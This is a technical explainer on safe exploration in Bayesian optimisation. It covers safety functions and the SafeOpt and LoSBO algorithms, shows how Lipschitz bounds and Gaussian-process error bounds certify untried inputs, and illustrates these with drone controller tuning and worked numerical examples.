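# Safe exploration and its assumptions about unknown safety functions: Lipschitz bounds, Gaussian processes, failure limits, classifiers and ensembles

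## What is a safety function, and why must safe exploration assume something about it?

Safe exploration is learning by trial and error when some trials do serious harm and nobody knows in advance which ones. The learner has to identify the harmful trials while running none of them, or at least few. An engineer tuning a flying robot faces this problem because some settings make the robot crash. So does a chemist adjusting a reactor that must never overheat, or a doctor looking for a better dose. Researchers work on the problem in several fields, including reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input of an unknown function with as few evaluations as possible.

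### One case and its general form

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, automatically tuned the position controller of a small four-rotor drone. The controller has two adjustable numbers, called gains. It multiplies the drone's distance from its target by one gain and the drone's velocity by the other, then adds the results to get the commanded tilt angle. Each trial is a five-second flight in which the target jumps by one metre, and the pair of gains is scored on tracking errors and control effort. The candidates were 10,000 pairs on a grid, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1. The grid deliberately included positive gains, which crash the drone.

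Here the *safety function* is the unknown function that maps each pair to its score. A pair is safe if its score is at least the *safety threshold* h, which the researchers set to 0 on a scale tied to the initial controller's performance. Trying an unsafe pair is a *failure*. Before the first flight, the researchers knew one safe pair, the *safe seed* (−0.4, −0.4), which gave a stable controller with poor performance.

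They took their rule for choosing the next trial from SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. After each flight, the algorithm computes the *certified set*, which is all the pairs that must be safe if its assumptions hold, given the data. From that set it keeps the pairs that might be the best and those whose trial might enlarge the set. It then chooses the one with the most uncertain score for the next flight.

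After thirty flights the drone responded quickly and smoothly, and no trial had fallen below the threshold, though one run without failures does not guarantee safety. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with the controller setting (0.1, 0.1), where its uncertainty was greatest, and that setting makes the drone unstable.

In general, the threshold must be below the seed's own score. The score of an untried neighbour is always somewhat uncertain, so the lowest score it might have is slightly below the seed's. If the threshold equalled the seed's score, no neighbour could be certified and the certified set would never grow.

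Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, define the problem using a set D of inputs, an unknown function f that assigns a real number to each input, and a known threshold h. The truly safe inputs form the set S = {x in D : f(x) ≥ h}, of which the learner knows only a non-empty part S₀, the seed. At step t the algorithm tries an input xₜ and receives a measurement yₜ = f(xₜ) + noise. It chooses xₜ from Sₜ, the set of inputs it currently certifies as safe, by maximising an acquisition function, which scores how useful a trial would be. Sₜ is the algorithm's inference about S, and promising no failures means claiming that Sₜ never contains an input outside S.

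In the drone flights, one function measured both performance and safety, but the two often differ. A controller with high gains can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot, as Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*. Their version therefore allows any number of separate safety functions, and an input is safe only if every one of them reaches its threshold. One such function might return the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle during the trial. The algorithm never reaches a safe region if nothing it learns around the seed can certify a way into it, so it should be judged against the best input in the safely reachable part of D rather than the best safe input overall.

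### Which constraints are about safety, and what a failure reveals

*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, a survey by Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), separates feasibility constraints from safety constraints. A feasibility constraint determines whether an input is of practical use, and violating it has no serious consequence. Violating a safety constraint means that evaluating the input breaks the equipment or hurts someone. Most constraints in engineering are not safety constraints in this sense. An input can satisfy either kind of constraint while violating the other.

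The same constraint can be used in constrained optimisation or safe optimisation. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a limit on how far a controller overshoots its target. In constrained optimisation, only the final controller has to respect the limit, whereas in safe optimisation every trial does. If the engineer can compute a constraint before the experiment, no exploration is needed to learn it, because the inputs that violate it can be excluded in advance.

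Trials also differ in whether they return a safety value or only a label, safe or unsafe. A value just above h suggests that the boundary may be close, but the label "safe" is the same at any distance from it. Kim and colleagues describe a mixed case, in which a safe trial yields a number but a failed one yields only the fact of failure, because the experiment stopped before anything could be measured. The quadruped in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020) learned to jump under these conditions, with a reward measured only after each success. Engineers often fill in the missing value with a fixed penalty for a crash. Stenger and colleagues warn that this can take substantial expert knowledge, since a poorly chosen penalty creates a sudden jump in the data at the boundary, where the usual models need the function to be smooth.

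### What a method can promise

The strictest guarantee is that f(xₜ) ≥ h at every step, with certainty. It requires a limit on the measurement noise as well as an assumption about f, because a single reading with unlimited error could make an unsafe region look safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe obtain this guarantee by assuming bounded noise and a known Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast f can change.

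A more common guarantee is that, with high probability, no failure occurs during the whole run. Formally, the probability that f(xₜ) ≥ h for all t is at least 1 − δ, where the user picks δ. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved a theorem of this form in a 2016 paper. The condition "for all t" must be inside the probability because small risks on each trial add up over a run. If each trial were safe with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a run of thirty flights would have only about a 21 per cent chance of no failures.

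*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024), like most of this literature, treats f as fixed and only the data as random. A δ of 0.01 therefore accounts for unlucky measurements, but not for the chance that the assumption about f is wrong.

Weaker guarantees allow some failures but limit how many. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, bound the violation rate, the number of failures in T trials divided by T. Their method keeps this rate at or below a chosen α when safety feedback is noiseless, and does so with probability at least 1 − δ when it is noisy. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, give the example of a blood-pressure drug trial in which the new treatment may do worse than the standard one, by more than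 a set tolerance, in at most 1 per cent of steps. Over a thousand steps, this permits up to ten failures, and the bound does not limit how bad each one is.

A limit on the *expected* number of failures constrains any single run even less. With a limit of one expected failure per run, nine runs could have no failures and a tenth could have ten.

Finally, a *failure budget* is a fixed number of failures after which the search must stop. Hard safety means a budget of zero. The budget can be large when a failure only crashes a simulation. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, give the example of a child learning to ride a bicycle, who falls several times but is seldom badly hurt and learns a lot from each fall. Their algorithm adjusts its risk to the budget. The search cannot exceed its budget, but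 it may stop before finding anything good.

### Why data alone cannot certify an untried input

Suppose every trial so far was safe and the measurements contain no noise. For any untried input x\*, some function fits all the data and is safe at x\*, and another fits the same data but drops below h only at x\*. An algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it must treat x\* the same way, and if it tries x\*, it fails in one of them. Randomising does not help, because the algorithm would try x\* with the same probability in both cases.

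An algorithm that must avoid failure on every conceivable safety function can therefore never test an input outside its seed. More data doesn't change this. Even if the researchers had flown 9,999 of their 10,000 pairs of gains without a crash, the last pair could still cause one.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same conclusion for robots and other agents whose dynamics are unknown. It describes the demand for safety without prior knowledge as generally ill-posed, because no policy (rule for choosing actions) can count as safe without structural assumptions.

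Berkenkamp and colleagues explain in the 2016 paper why they need both a seed and an assumption about f. Without a seed, no first trial is known to be safe. Smoothness cannot supply one, because lowering a smooth function by a constant leaves it just as smooth and may push its value below the threshold at every input. The assumption is needed to show that any input outside the seed is safe. In robotics, the seed often comes from a simulator or an engineer's experience, and it is usually easier to supply than the assumption.

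Safe exploration must assume something about the constraint function, even though the violation-rate guarantee of Zhang and colleagues holds for any such function. Their method learns from failures, does not allow a target violation rate of zero, and starts from an input known to be safe.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

A learner can still remain safe by staying at the seed and doing nothing new, but this isn't acceptable if it must also do well. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this dilemma with what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading permanently to high reward and the other permanently to low reward, and it cannot tell beforehand which is which.

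Performance is usually measured by *regret*, the total reward that the best behaviour would have earned minus what the agent earned. A good learner has sublinear regret, which means its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per round and Hell gives 0, and a fair coin flip determines which action leads where. Whatever the agent does first, it has a one-half chance of landing in Hell, where its regret is T. Its expected regret is therefore T/2, so for at least one of the two arrangements its expected regret is T/2 or more. No learning algorithm can avoid this, because the agent finds out where the actions lead only after making a choice it can't reverse.

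Plaut and colleagues group the known solutions by their assumptions. Much of the theory assumes that every error is recoverable, for instance because someone resets the agent from time to time. Other work gives the agent prior knowledge or lets it ask a mentor. Some papers build recoverability into the definition of regret by comparing the agent only with the best continuation from its current state. An agent in Hell then has zero regret, since no action there is better than any other.

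### Two impossibility theorems

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) shows that the dilemma remains hard to resolve even when similar situations have similar outcomes and the agent can sit out a round. In each round, the agent receives an input x, a point in n-dimensional space drawn independently from some distribution. It either abstains, which earns 0, or commits, which means following an existing policy. Committing earns a reward r(x) of at most 1, with no lower limit. The model assumes that r is Lipschitz, so that it changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, and that r is positive at the origin. The origin represents the familiar situation and serves as a safe seed, and distance from it measures unfamiliarity. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

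Their first theorem concerns incautious algorithms, which always commit in the first round. If the input distribution has such heavy tails that an input's expected distance from the origin is infinite, then there is a reward function for which every such algorithm has infinite expected regret.

To prove this, let r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. This function satisfies all the assumptions. Regret is never negative, so the total is at least the regret of round one. In that round, abstaining would have earned 0 and committing earned 1 − L‖x₁‖, so the regret is at least L‖x₁‖ − 1. The expected value of ‖x₁‖ is infinite, so the expected total regret is also infinite.

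The result extends to algorithms that commit in the first round with some constant probability, or that first abstain for a constant number of rounds. It depends on the heavy tails, because if the expected distance is finite, the Lipschitz bound limits the expected loss of one commit to at most L times that expected distance. The theorem rules out the standard practice, in algorithms for such problems, of trying each action once before accounting for risk.

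The second theorem shows that caution stops helping when every input lies at distance exactly T from the origin, where T is again the number of rounds. In that case, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear expected regret.

The proof uses two reward functions, r⁺(x) = 1 and r⁻(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, and picks one by a fair coin flip. At distance T, r⁻ equals 1 − LT, which is negative once T exceeds 1/L. The agent has no information about which function was picked until it first commits. If it ever commits, the function is r⁻ with probability one half, and the agent loses LT − 1 on that commit, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. If it never commits, the function is r⁺ with probability one half, and the agent forgoes a reward of 1 in each of T rounds, so its expected regret is at least T/2. Both bounds grow linearly with T. Mixing committing and abstaining does no better than the smaller bound,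 so the algorithm's expected regret grows at least linearly with T on at least one of the two reward functions.

The Lipschitz assumption holds throughout this second proof, but from the origin it implies only that the reward at distance T is at least r(0) − LT, which rules out almost nothing. An assumption that links tried points to untried ones is useful near the tried points and becomes less useful with distance.

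When the distribution of inputs stays fixed as T grows, Liaw and Plaut obtain sublinear regret with an algorithm that abstains whenever an input lies farther out than about ln T. This does not provide hard safety, because inside that radius the algorithm commits in regions it has never tried and stops only after losses have accumulated there. The Lipschitz bound limits each loss to roughly L ln T.

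### Four families of assumption

In 2021, Kim and colleagues reviewed 18 algorithms and grouped most of them by how they judge an untried input. Seven rely on Lipschitz continuity, two use the lower end of a confidence interval directly, and five use a classifier. The other four come from evolutionary computing, which repeatedly selects and combines candidate solutions. One of these gives an untried input the label of its nearest tried neighbour, and the other three make no prediction but exclude inputs that proved unsafe from the population used to produce new candidates. The grouping is now dated, and it was never sharply divided, since six of the seven Lipschitz algorithms also use a Gaussian process, a probability model over functions. The survey treats tolerance for failures as part of the problem statement, not as a group of methods.

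The assumptions fall into four families. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the safety function can change, so one trial well above the threshold shows that nearby inputs are safe too. A Gaussian-process model uses an assumption about smoothness to calculate a margin of error at every untried input, and the method permits inputs whose whole margin lies above the threshold. A classifier learns the border between safe and unsafe inputs from labelled examples, assuming that similar inputs tend to share a label. A failure limit reflects a judgement that a certain number or rate of failures is acceptable, and lets the method learn from them.

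## How does a Lipschitz bound certify untried points?

A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L·d(x, x') for every pair of inputs x and x', where d is a chosen measure of the distance between inputs. On a graph of f, no straight line through two points of the curve is steeper than L. Any number larger than a valid L is also valid, so a safety method needs only an upper bound on the constant.

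### From one measurement to a safe region

Suppose a trial at x returns the measurement y, and the noise is never larger than E. The true value f(x) is then at least y − E. Moving from x to x' can lower the value by at most L·d(x, x'), so

f(x') ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x').

If the right-hand side is at least h, then x' is safe. Every input within (y − E − h)/L of x passes this test, and that distance is the certified radius.

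Suppose the safety threshold h is 0, the reading y at x is 1.1, the error bound E is 0.1 and the Lipschitz constant L is 2. The true value at x is at least 1.0 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the certified radius is 0.5. With a reading of 0.1, the radius would be zero and the trial would certify no new points.

After several trials, each one gives a lower bound at x', and the highest is the one to use. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, proved that this is the tightest lower bound anyone can derive from the data, L and E. If the bound at some input is below h, then some function consistent with the data, L and E is unsafe there, so a method needs stronger assumptions to certify that input from the same data.

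Averaging repeated measurements does not help, because the noise assumption limits only the size of each error, and every error could be +E. Repeating a trial enlarges the region only if a later reading is higher. If f(x) is 1.0, a reading of 0.9 certifies a radius of 0.4 and a reading of 1.1 certifies 0.5. No number of repetitions can certify a larger radius than 0.5.

### LoSBO and its proof

In their 2024 paper, Fiedler and colleagues built this certificate into an algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). The certified set starts as the safe seed. In each round, the algorithm picks an input from the set, measures it, and adds every input within the certified radius of that trial. It never removes inputs from the set. LoSBO uses a Gaussian process to help choose which certified input to try, by the same selection rule as SafeOpt, but not to certify inputs.

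We can prove by induction on the rounds that LoSBO never fails. At the start, every input in the certified set is safe, because the seed is safe by assumption. Now suppose that every input in the set is safe at round t. The algorithm tries some xₜ from the set, so this trial is safe. It then adds only inputs x with yₜ − E − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ h. Since f(xₜ) ≥ yₜ − E by the noise bound and f(x) ≥ f(xₜ) − L·d(xₜ, x) by the Lipschitz condition, each added x satisfies f(x) ≥ yₜ − E − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ h. Every input in the set is therefore still safe at round t + 1.

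If the first trial in the example is at 0 on a line, the certified set runs from −0.5 to 0.5. If a second trial at 0.5 measures 0.9, its radius is 0.4 and the set now reaches the point 0.9. If it measures 0.3, the set reaches only 0.6. Each extension depends on a new measurement and not on the previous lower bound, so errors don't build up, and the twentieth extension is as trustworthy as the first if L and E are right.

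The guarantee is deterministic, so it doesn't need a failure probability δ to allow for unlucky data. It also holds for any method of choosing the next trial, statistical or not, because the proof requires only that xₜ come from the certified set. An engineer could pick the trials from that set by hand, or change the Gaussian process halfway through a run, without affecting safety.

Even when all the assumptions hold, noise can make a safe trial look like a failure, which might set off an emergency stop. At the edge of the certified set the true value may be exactly 0, and noise of −0.1 would then produce a reading below the threshold. Fiedler and colleagues suggest avoiding such false alarms by setting E to twice the real noise bound. In the example this shortens the radius from 0.5 to 0.45, and the reading at any newly certified input is then at least h.

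Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO explores everything it safely could. The proof for SafeOpt needs the Gaussian process to determine both the certified set and the choice of trials, but LoSBO uses it only to choose trials. LoSBO tries an input to enlarge the set only if the model's optimistic estimate there is high enough, so if that estimate is too low, it may skip the one input that would have opened up a new region. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such cases exist, though they saw none in their experiments. A user who sees the search stall can widen the model's error margins without reducing safety.

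### What breaks the certificate

Setting L too low is the most direct way to break the certificate. If the true constant in the example is 4, the function can fall from 1 to the threshold within a distance of 0.25, and to −1 within 0.5. Only the inner half of the certified radius is then sure to be safe, which is half of the interval on a line, a quarter of the area of a disc, and one sixty-fourth of the volume of a six-dimensional ball.

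A small first step might expose the mistake. If f falls at a rate of 4, a trial at 0.2 would return about 0.2, which is lower than L = 2 allows. But the algorithm may take a larger step, because its selection rule favors inputs with high model uncertainty, and these tend to lie far from earlier trials, near the edge of the certified set.

No finite L is valid if the safety function jumps. For example, a safety function might be based on the contact force between a robot arm and a wall. This force is zero at every setting that stops the arm short of the wall and suddenly large at the first setting that reaches it, so readings at safe settings don't show that the jump is near. Engineers can often avoid this problem by measuring something that changes gradually, such as the clearance between the arm and the wall. Similarly, a part that snaps under load usually stretches first, so strain makes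 a better safety function than whether the part is still whole.

Noise larger than E also invalidates the certificate, but only when it makes a reading too high. If f(x) is 0.6 and an error of 0.5 produces the reading 1.1, the algorithm still certifies a radius of 0.5, and at that distance the function can be as low as −0.4. The algorithm never removes points from the set, so any that it certifies from a bad reading stay there.

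Many common noise models have no upper limit, so with them the guarantee is only probabilistic. If the noise is normally distributed and E is three standard deviations, each reading has about a 0.13 per cent chance of being too high by more than E. Over thirty trials, the chance of at least one such reading is about 4 per cent. Raising E to 3.4 standard deviations lowers that chance to about 1 per cent.

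The distance d can also be wrong, and the worst case is when it leaves out a physical factor that affects safety. When d compares only the gains, two drone flights with identical gains are at distance zero. If only one carries a heavy load, their safety values may differ widely, and no L can account for a difference at distance zero. The engineer has to include the load as an input or keep it fixed.

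A poorly scaled distance makes certification too cautious but not unsafe, as long as L is valid for that distance. Suppose f changes by up to 10 per unit of one input and by only 0.1 per unit of another. With ordinary distance, L has to be about 10, so a safety margin of 1 certifies steps of only 0.1 along either input, though the second input alone could safely move by 10. To reduce this excess caution, Milanese and Novara estimate the steepest slope along each input from a rough preliminary model and rescale the inputs to match. If those estimates are too low, the resulting bound can certify unsafe points.

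### The price of a high L in many dimensions

An engineer who doubts that L is large enough can raise it, but this shrinks the certified radius. With L = 20 instead of 2, the radius in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.05. LoSBO works on a finite grid of inputs, so if neighbouring grid points are 0.1 apart, a radius of 0.05 reaches none of them and the search cannot go beyond the inputs it started with.

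The number of trials needed to certify the whole space grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose the inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and define distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate, so that each trial certifies a cube with sides of twice the radius. Suppose also that each measurement exceeds the threshold by 1 after subtracting the noise bound. With L = 2, one trial at the centre certifies the whole space in any number of dimensions. With L = 20, each trial certifies a cube with sides of 0.1, and covering the space takes at least 10 trials in one dimension, 100 in two and a million in six. In general, multiplying L by c multiplies this minimum by about c to the power of the dimension. LoSBO needs even more trials because each one must lie inside the region already certified, so the cubes overlap.

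Exponential growth of this kind also appears in related problems that don't involve safety. In 2021, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz studied how many evaluations it takes to find a value of a Lipschitz function and certify that it is within ε of the maximum. Under a weak condition on the domain, the best possible number is nearly proportional to the integral of 1/(max f − f(x) + ε)^d over all inputs, where d is the dimension. Inputs with values close to the maximum contribute most, because an algorithm has to examine them closely to rule them out. *The sample complexity of level set approximation* (2020) studies how to locate the inputs where a function takes a given value, as one must to find a safety boundary. Its general upper bound on the number of evaluations contains a factor of 4^d, which falls to 2^d if the algorithm spaces its evaluations well. Both results allow evaluations anywhere,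 including at unsafe inputs.

However, a search for a good input does not have to cover the whole space. If the certified radius stays at 0.05, about twenty trials in a straight line can reach a point at distance 1, whether the space has two dimensions or ten. The difficulty is knowing which direction to take, and a good statistical model can save many trials by helping to choose it.

The grid also becomes too large to compute with, because its size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 values per input, as in the drone flights, a grid for six inputs would have a trillion points. Fiedler and colleagues therefore proposed LoS-GP-UCB, a variant of LoSBO without a grid. LoSBO's certified set consists of the seed and a ball around each trial, so the variant can search ball by ball. In each ball it starts several local searches for the point with the highest optimistic estimate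 (the Gaussian process's mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation), and it then tries the best point found in any ball. The same safety proof applies. The variant makes it practical to compute the next trial when there are many inputs, but the balls are just as small as before.

### Estimating L from data

If L is unknown, one can estimate it from the trials. The classic estimator, which R. G. Strongin published in 1973, computes the slope |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)|/d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of trials and multiplies the largest by a safety factor.

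Noise can make this estimate far too high. If a function has the same value at two inputs 0.001 apart, but the readings have errors of +0.1 and −0.1, the estimated slope is 200. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for this by subtracting twice the noise bound from each difference in readings before dividing by the distance between the inputs. If the inputs are also noisy, it adds twice their noise bound to that distance.

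The corrected estimate can never exceed the true constant, but it can be too low, which is the unsafe direction, because the steepest slope may be somewhere nobody has tried. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states more generally that, unless every input has been sampled, data can yield a lower confidence bound on L but no upper bound. A safety factor such as Strongin's may raise the estimate above the true value, but the choice of factor is then an assumption.

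Statistical guarantees for these estimates usually concern inputs drawn at random. The 2020 paper on model invalidation relies on one such result, in which about 460 random samples are enough to be 99 per cent sure that fewer than one further draw in a hundred would break the estimated bound. An exploring algorithm doesn't choose its trials at random, though, and may go straight to the points that break the bound. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) fits a probability density to the sampled slopes and uses it to estimate L. In its worst-case analysis, n uniformly random samples miss a tolerance δ with probability at most 3·exp(−nκδ^(2m−1)), where m is the number of inputs and κ depends only on m. By this bound, halving the tolerance takes twice as many samples for one input and 2,048 times as many for six.

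Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, showed that no estimator can avoid this kind of growth. They also assumed a limit K on the function's second derivatives, so that its slope cannot change too abruptly. For a cube with sides of length M and noiseless measurements, any method that guarantees an error below ε needs at least (C·M·K/ε)^d evaluations, with C = 1/20 for ordinary distance. If M = 1, K = 100 and ε = 1, the minimum is 25 evaluations for two inputs and 15,625 for six. Their own estimator divides the space into cells, fits a plane to the data in each and uses the steepest plane. The number of evaluations it needs grows at the same rate as this minimum. Someone who knew K could calculate an upper bound on L from sampled slopes, because the slope could not rise far between neighbouring samples, but they would then have to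 justify K instead of L.

For hard safety, Fiedler and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that every sample used to estimate L is itself a trial and must already be safe. AdaLIPO, an optimisation algorithm by Malherbe and Vayatis in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017), shows the conflict because it learns L from evaluations at uniformly random inputs across the whole domain. On the drone's grid, about a quarter of the pairs have at least one positive gain, so ten random flights would almost certainly include a crash. Sampling only near the seed avoids the crashes, but it measures slopes where the drone flies well, not where it begins to lose control.

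Estimating L is less of a problem when the data already exist or come from harmless trials. Milanese and Novara, for example, fitted models to recorded data from a water heater and a vehicle with controlled suspension. They suggest using the steepest slope in a preliminary model, such as a neural network, to help choose L. This puts no one at risk, but it can still miss the steepest part of the function if the records contain no dangerous operation.

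### Bounds from engineering knowledge

The best reply to these objections is that engineers often know a limit on L before any trial. Fiedler and colleagues point out in their 2025 summary for control engineers that the limit can come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and that control engineering has long used bounds on rates of change and on noise.

Suppose 10 kilograms of water is heated for ten minutes and must not exceed 80 °C. The input is the heater's power, and the safety function is 80 minus the final temperature. Each extra watt delivers 600 joules, which can warm the water by at most 0.0143 °C, and by less if heat escapes to the room. Conservation of energy therefore gives L = 0.0143 °C per watt. If a trial at 1,000 watts ends at 40 °C, measured to within half a degree, the margin is at least 39.5 degrees, and the bound certifies an increase of up to about 2,750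 watts.

The same calculation would be dangerous for a chemical reactor in which warmth speeds up a reaction that releases heat. One extra watt from the heater might then release far more than 600 joules in total, and the calculated L would be too low. The bound's validity depends on whether the engineer has thought of every source of heat, so Fiedler and colleagues leave it to practitioners to judge the bound case by case. In their own simulations, they computed L from the known test functions on a fine grid and added 10 per cent, so the simulations do not test this judgement.

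A good simulator can also reduce the L that the certificate needs. Milanese and Novara describe a version in which the engineer subtracts an approximate model g from the measurements and bounds only the slope of what is left. If the model's error changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, then

f(x') ≥ g(x') + y − g(x) − E − 0.5·d(x, x').

Suppose the simulator predicts a safety value of 1 everywhere, and a trial measures 1.1 with E = 0.1. The certified radius is then 2, four times the radius with L = 2 and no simulator. The engineer now has to know how fast the simulator's error changes instead of how fast safety changes.

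The proof also works under weaker conditions than a constant L and a constant E. The noise bound can vary with the input and over time, for example when a sensor is less accurate at high temperatures. Only readings that are too high can cause an unsafe point to be certified as safe, so it is enough to subtract the largest possible upward error at the input just tried.

The limit on how far f can fall can be any continuous, strictly increasing function of distance that is zero at distance zero, not only L·d(x, x'). Hölder continuity, for example, requires |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ c·d(x, x')^γ for some constant c and an exponent γ between 0 and 1. When γ is below 1, f can be infinitely steep at a point, as the square root is at zero.

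This generality makes exploration slower near the boundary. With c = 2 and γ = 1/2, the certified radius is the square of half the margin. A margin of 1 gives a radius of 0.25, compared with 0.5 under the Lipschitz condition with L = 2, and a margin of 0.1 gives only 0.0025, compared with 0.05. Jumps still cannot be certified, because any such limit on the fall shrinks to zero as two inputs come together.

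## How does a Gaussian process certify untried points?

The Lipschitz certificate for an untried input depends only on the reading that gives the highest lower bound. A Gaussian process instead uses all the readings to predict the value at every input, and gives a standard deviation for the likely error of each prediction. A safety method permits an input if the prediction minus some multiple of the standard deviation is at least the safety threshold h.

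### The kernel and the two formulas

In a Gaussian process, the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The user supplies a mean function, usually zero, and a *kernel* k(x, x'), which gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x') = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)),

where r is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the *length scale*. The values at two inputs have correlation 0.61 when they are one length scale apart and 0.01 at three. A user can give each input variable its own length scale, which deals with variables of very different sensitivity.

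Let y be the column of readings from t trials, K the t × t matrix of kernel values between the tried inputs, and c(x) the column of kernel values between x and each tried input. I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance that the user enters. After the trials, the mean and variance at x are

μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ(x)² = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹c(x).

The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The standard deviation σ(x) starts at its prior value, 1 for the kernel above, and decreases near inputs that have been tried.

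With ℓ = 1 and λ = 0.01, a single reading of 1.1 gives a mean of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 0.10 at the tried input. At distance 0.5, the mean is 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.48. At distance 3, they are almost back to their prior values of 0 and 1, so if the threshold is 0, the process certifies nothing at that distance.

The second formula does not include the readings y. As long as the kernel stays the same, σ depends only on where the trials were, so surprising readings do not widen the margin.

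### One fixed function instead of a random draw

If the safety function really is a random draw from the process, then at any one input it lies within two standard deviations of the mean with a probability of about 95 per cent. But a drone's safety function is one fixed function. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) point out in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that safety guarantees need bounds that hold for a fixed function, called frequentist bounds, and that the standard deviation alone does not provide them.

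The usual replacement for the random draw is an assumption about the size of f. Every kernel has a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), a space of functions built from sums of kernel bumps,

f(x) = a₁k(x, z₁) + a₂k(x, z₂) + …,

together with the limits of such sums. The squared *RKHS norm* ‖f‖² of a finite sum is the total of aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs i and j. The assumption is that f belongs to this space and that ‖f‖ is at most a known number B.

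The norm is high for functions that are large or change quickly. With the squared exponential kernel, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. A function that equals 1 at two inputs one length scale apart has a norm of at least 1.1. If it changes from 1 to −1 between those inputs, its norm is at least 2.3, and if the same change happens within a tenth of a length scale, its norm is at least 20.

A bound B on the norm of f also implies a Lipschitz constant L, which the Lipschitz certificate requires. For the squared exponential kernel, |f(x) − f(x')| is at most (B/ℓ)·r, so L = B/ℓ. The norm bound also implies that |f(x)| is at most B.

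The norm bound is a stronger assumption than the Lipschitz condition because it also rules out sharp corners. Suppose B = 2 and ℓ = 1, so L = 2, and exact measurements give f(0) = f(1) = 1. Under the Lipschitz condition alone, f could fall in a straight line to 0 at the midpoint and rise again. With the norm bound, f is at least 0.75 there.

This follows from a second meaning of the standard deviation. If there is no noise and λ = 0, σ(x) is the largest value that a function with norm at most 1 can take at x if it is zero at every tried input. The error |f(x) − μ(x)| is therefore at most B·σ(x), without assuming that f was drawn at random.

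The two assumptions describe different functions. On a continuous interval, a random draw from a process with the squared exponential kernel has an infinite RKHS norm with probability 1, so no finite bound B holds for it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) notes that every function on a finite grid has a finite norm under this kernel. The only question there is how large the norm is.

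### The error bound and its multiplier

With noisy readings, the safety argument needs a bound that holds at every input and after every trial at once:

|f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x) for all x in D and all t ≥ 1, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation after t trials, and βₜ is the *confidence multiplier*. One multiplier that a computer can evaluate from the data is

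βₜ = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ).

B is the upper bound on the RKHS norm of f, and δ is the permitted probability that the bound ever fails. K, I and λ are as before, det is the determinant, and ln is the natural logarithm. The noise must average zero whatever happened in earlier trials, and its tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Noise that averages zero and never exceeds 0.1 in size meets these conditions with R = 0.1. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) extends bounds of this type to noise with heavier, sub-exponential tails.

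The formula follows from a theorem in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas gave a simpler proof of that theorem in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023). Fiedler and colleagues count the log-determinant twice when they state the formula in their 2024 preprint, but they use the form given here in the lines below that equation. The doubled version is also valid, but it makes the margin wider than necessary.

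The two terms of βₜ cover two sources of error. Even without noise, the mean differs from f because the trials do not determine f completely, and B·σₜ(x) covers this difference. The second term covers the error that noise adds. Its determinant grows with the variety of the trials. With λ = 0.01, the determinant is 101 after one trial. Repeating that trial raises it only to 201, while a second trial far away would instead raise it to about 10,200.

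Whitehouse and colleagues obtain a guarantee for the whole run by constructing a nonnegative quantity from the noise so far. It starts at 1, and its expected next value never exceeds its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The error bound holds at every input while the quantity stays below 1/δ, so the bound holds throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ, even though the algorithm chooses each input based on earlier readings.

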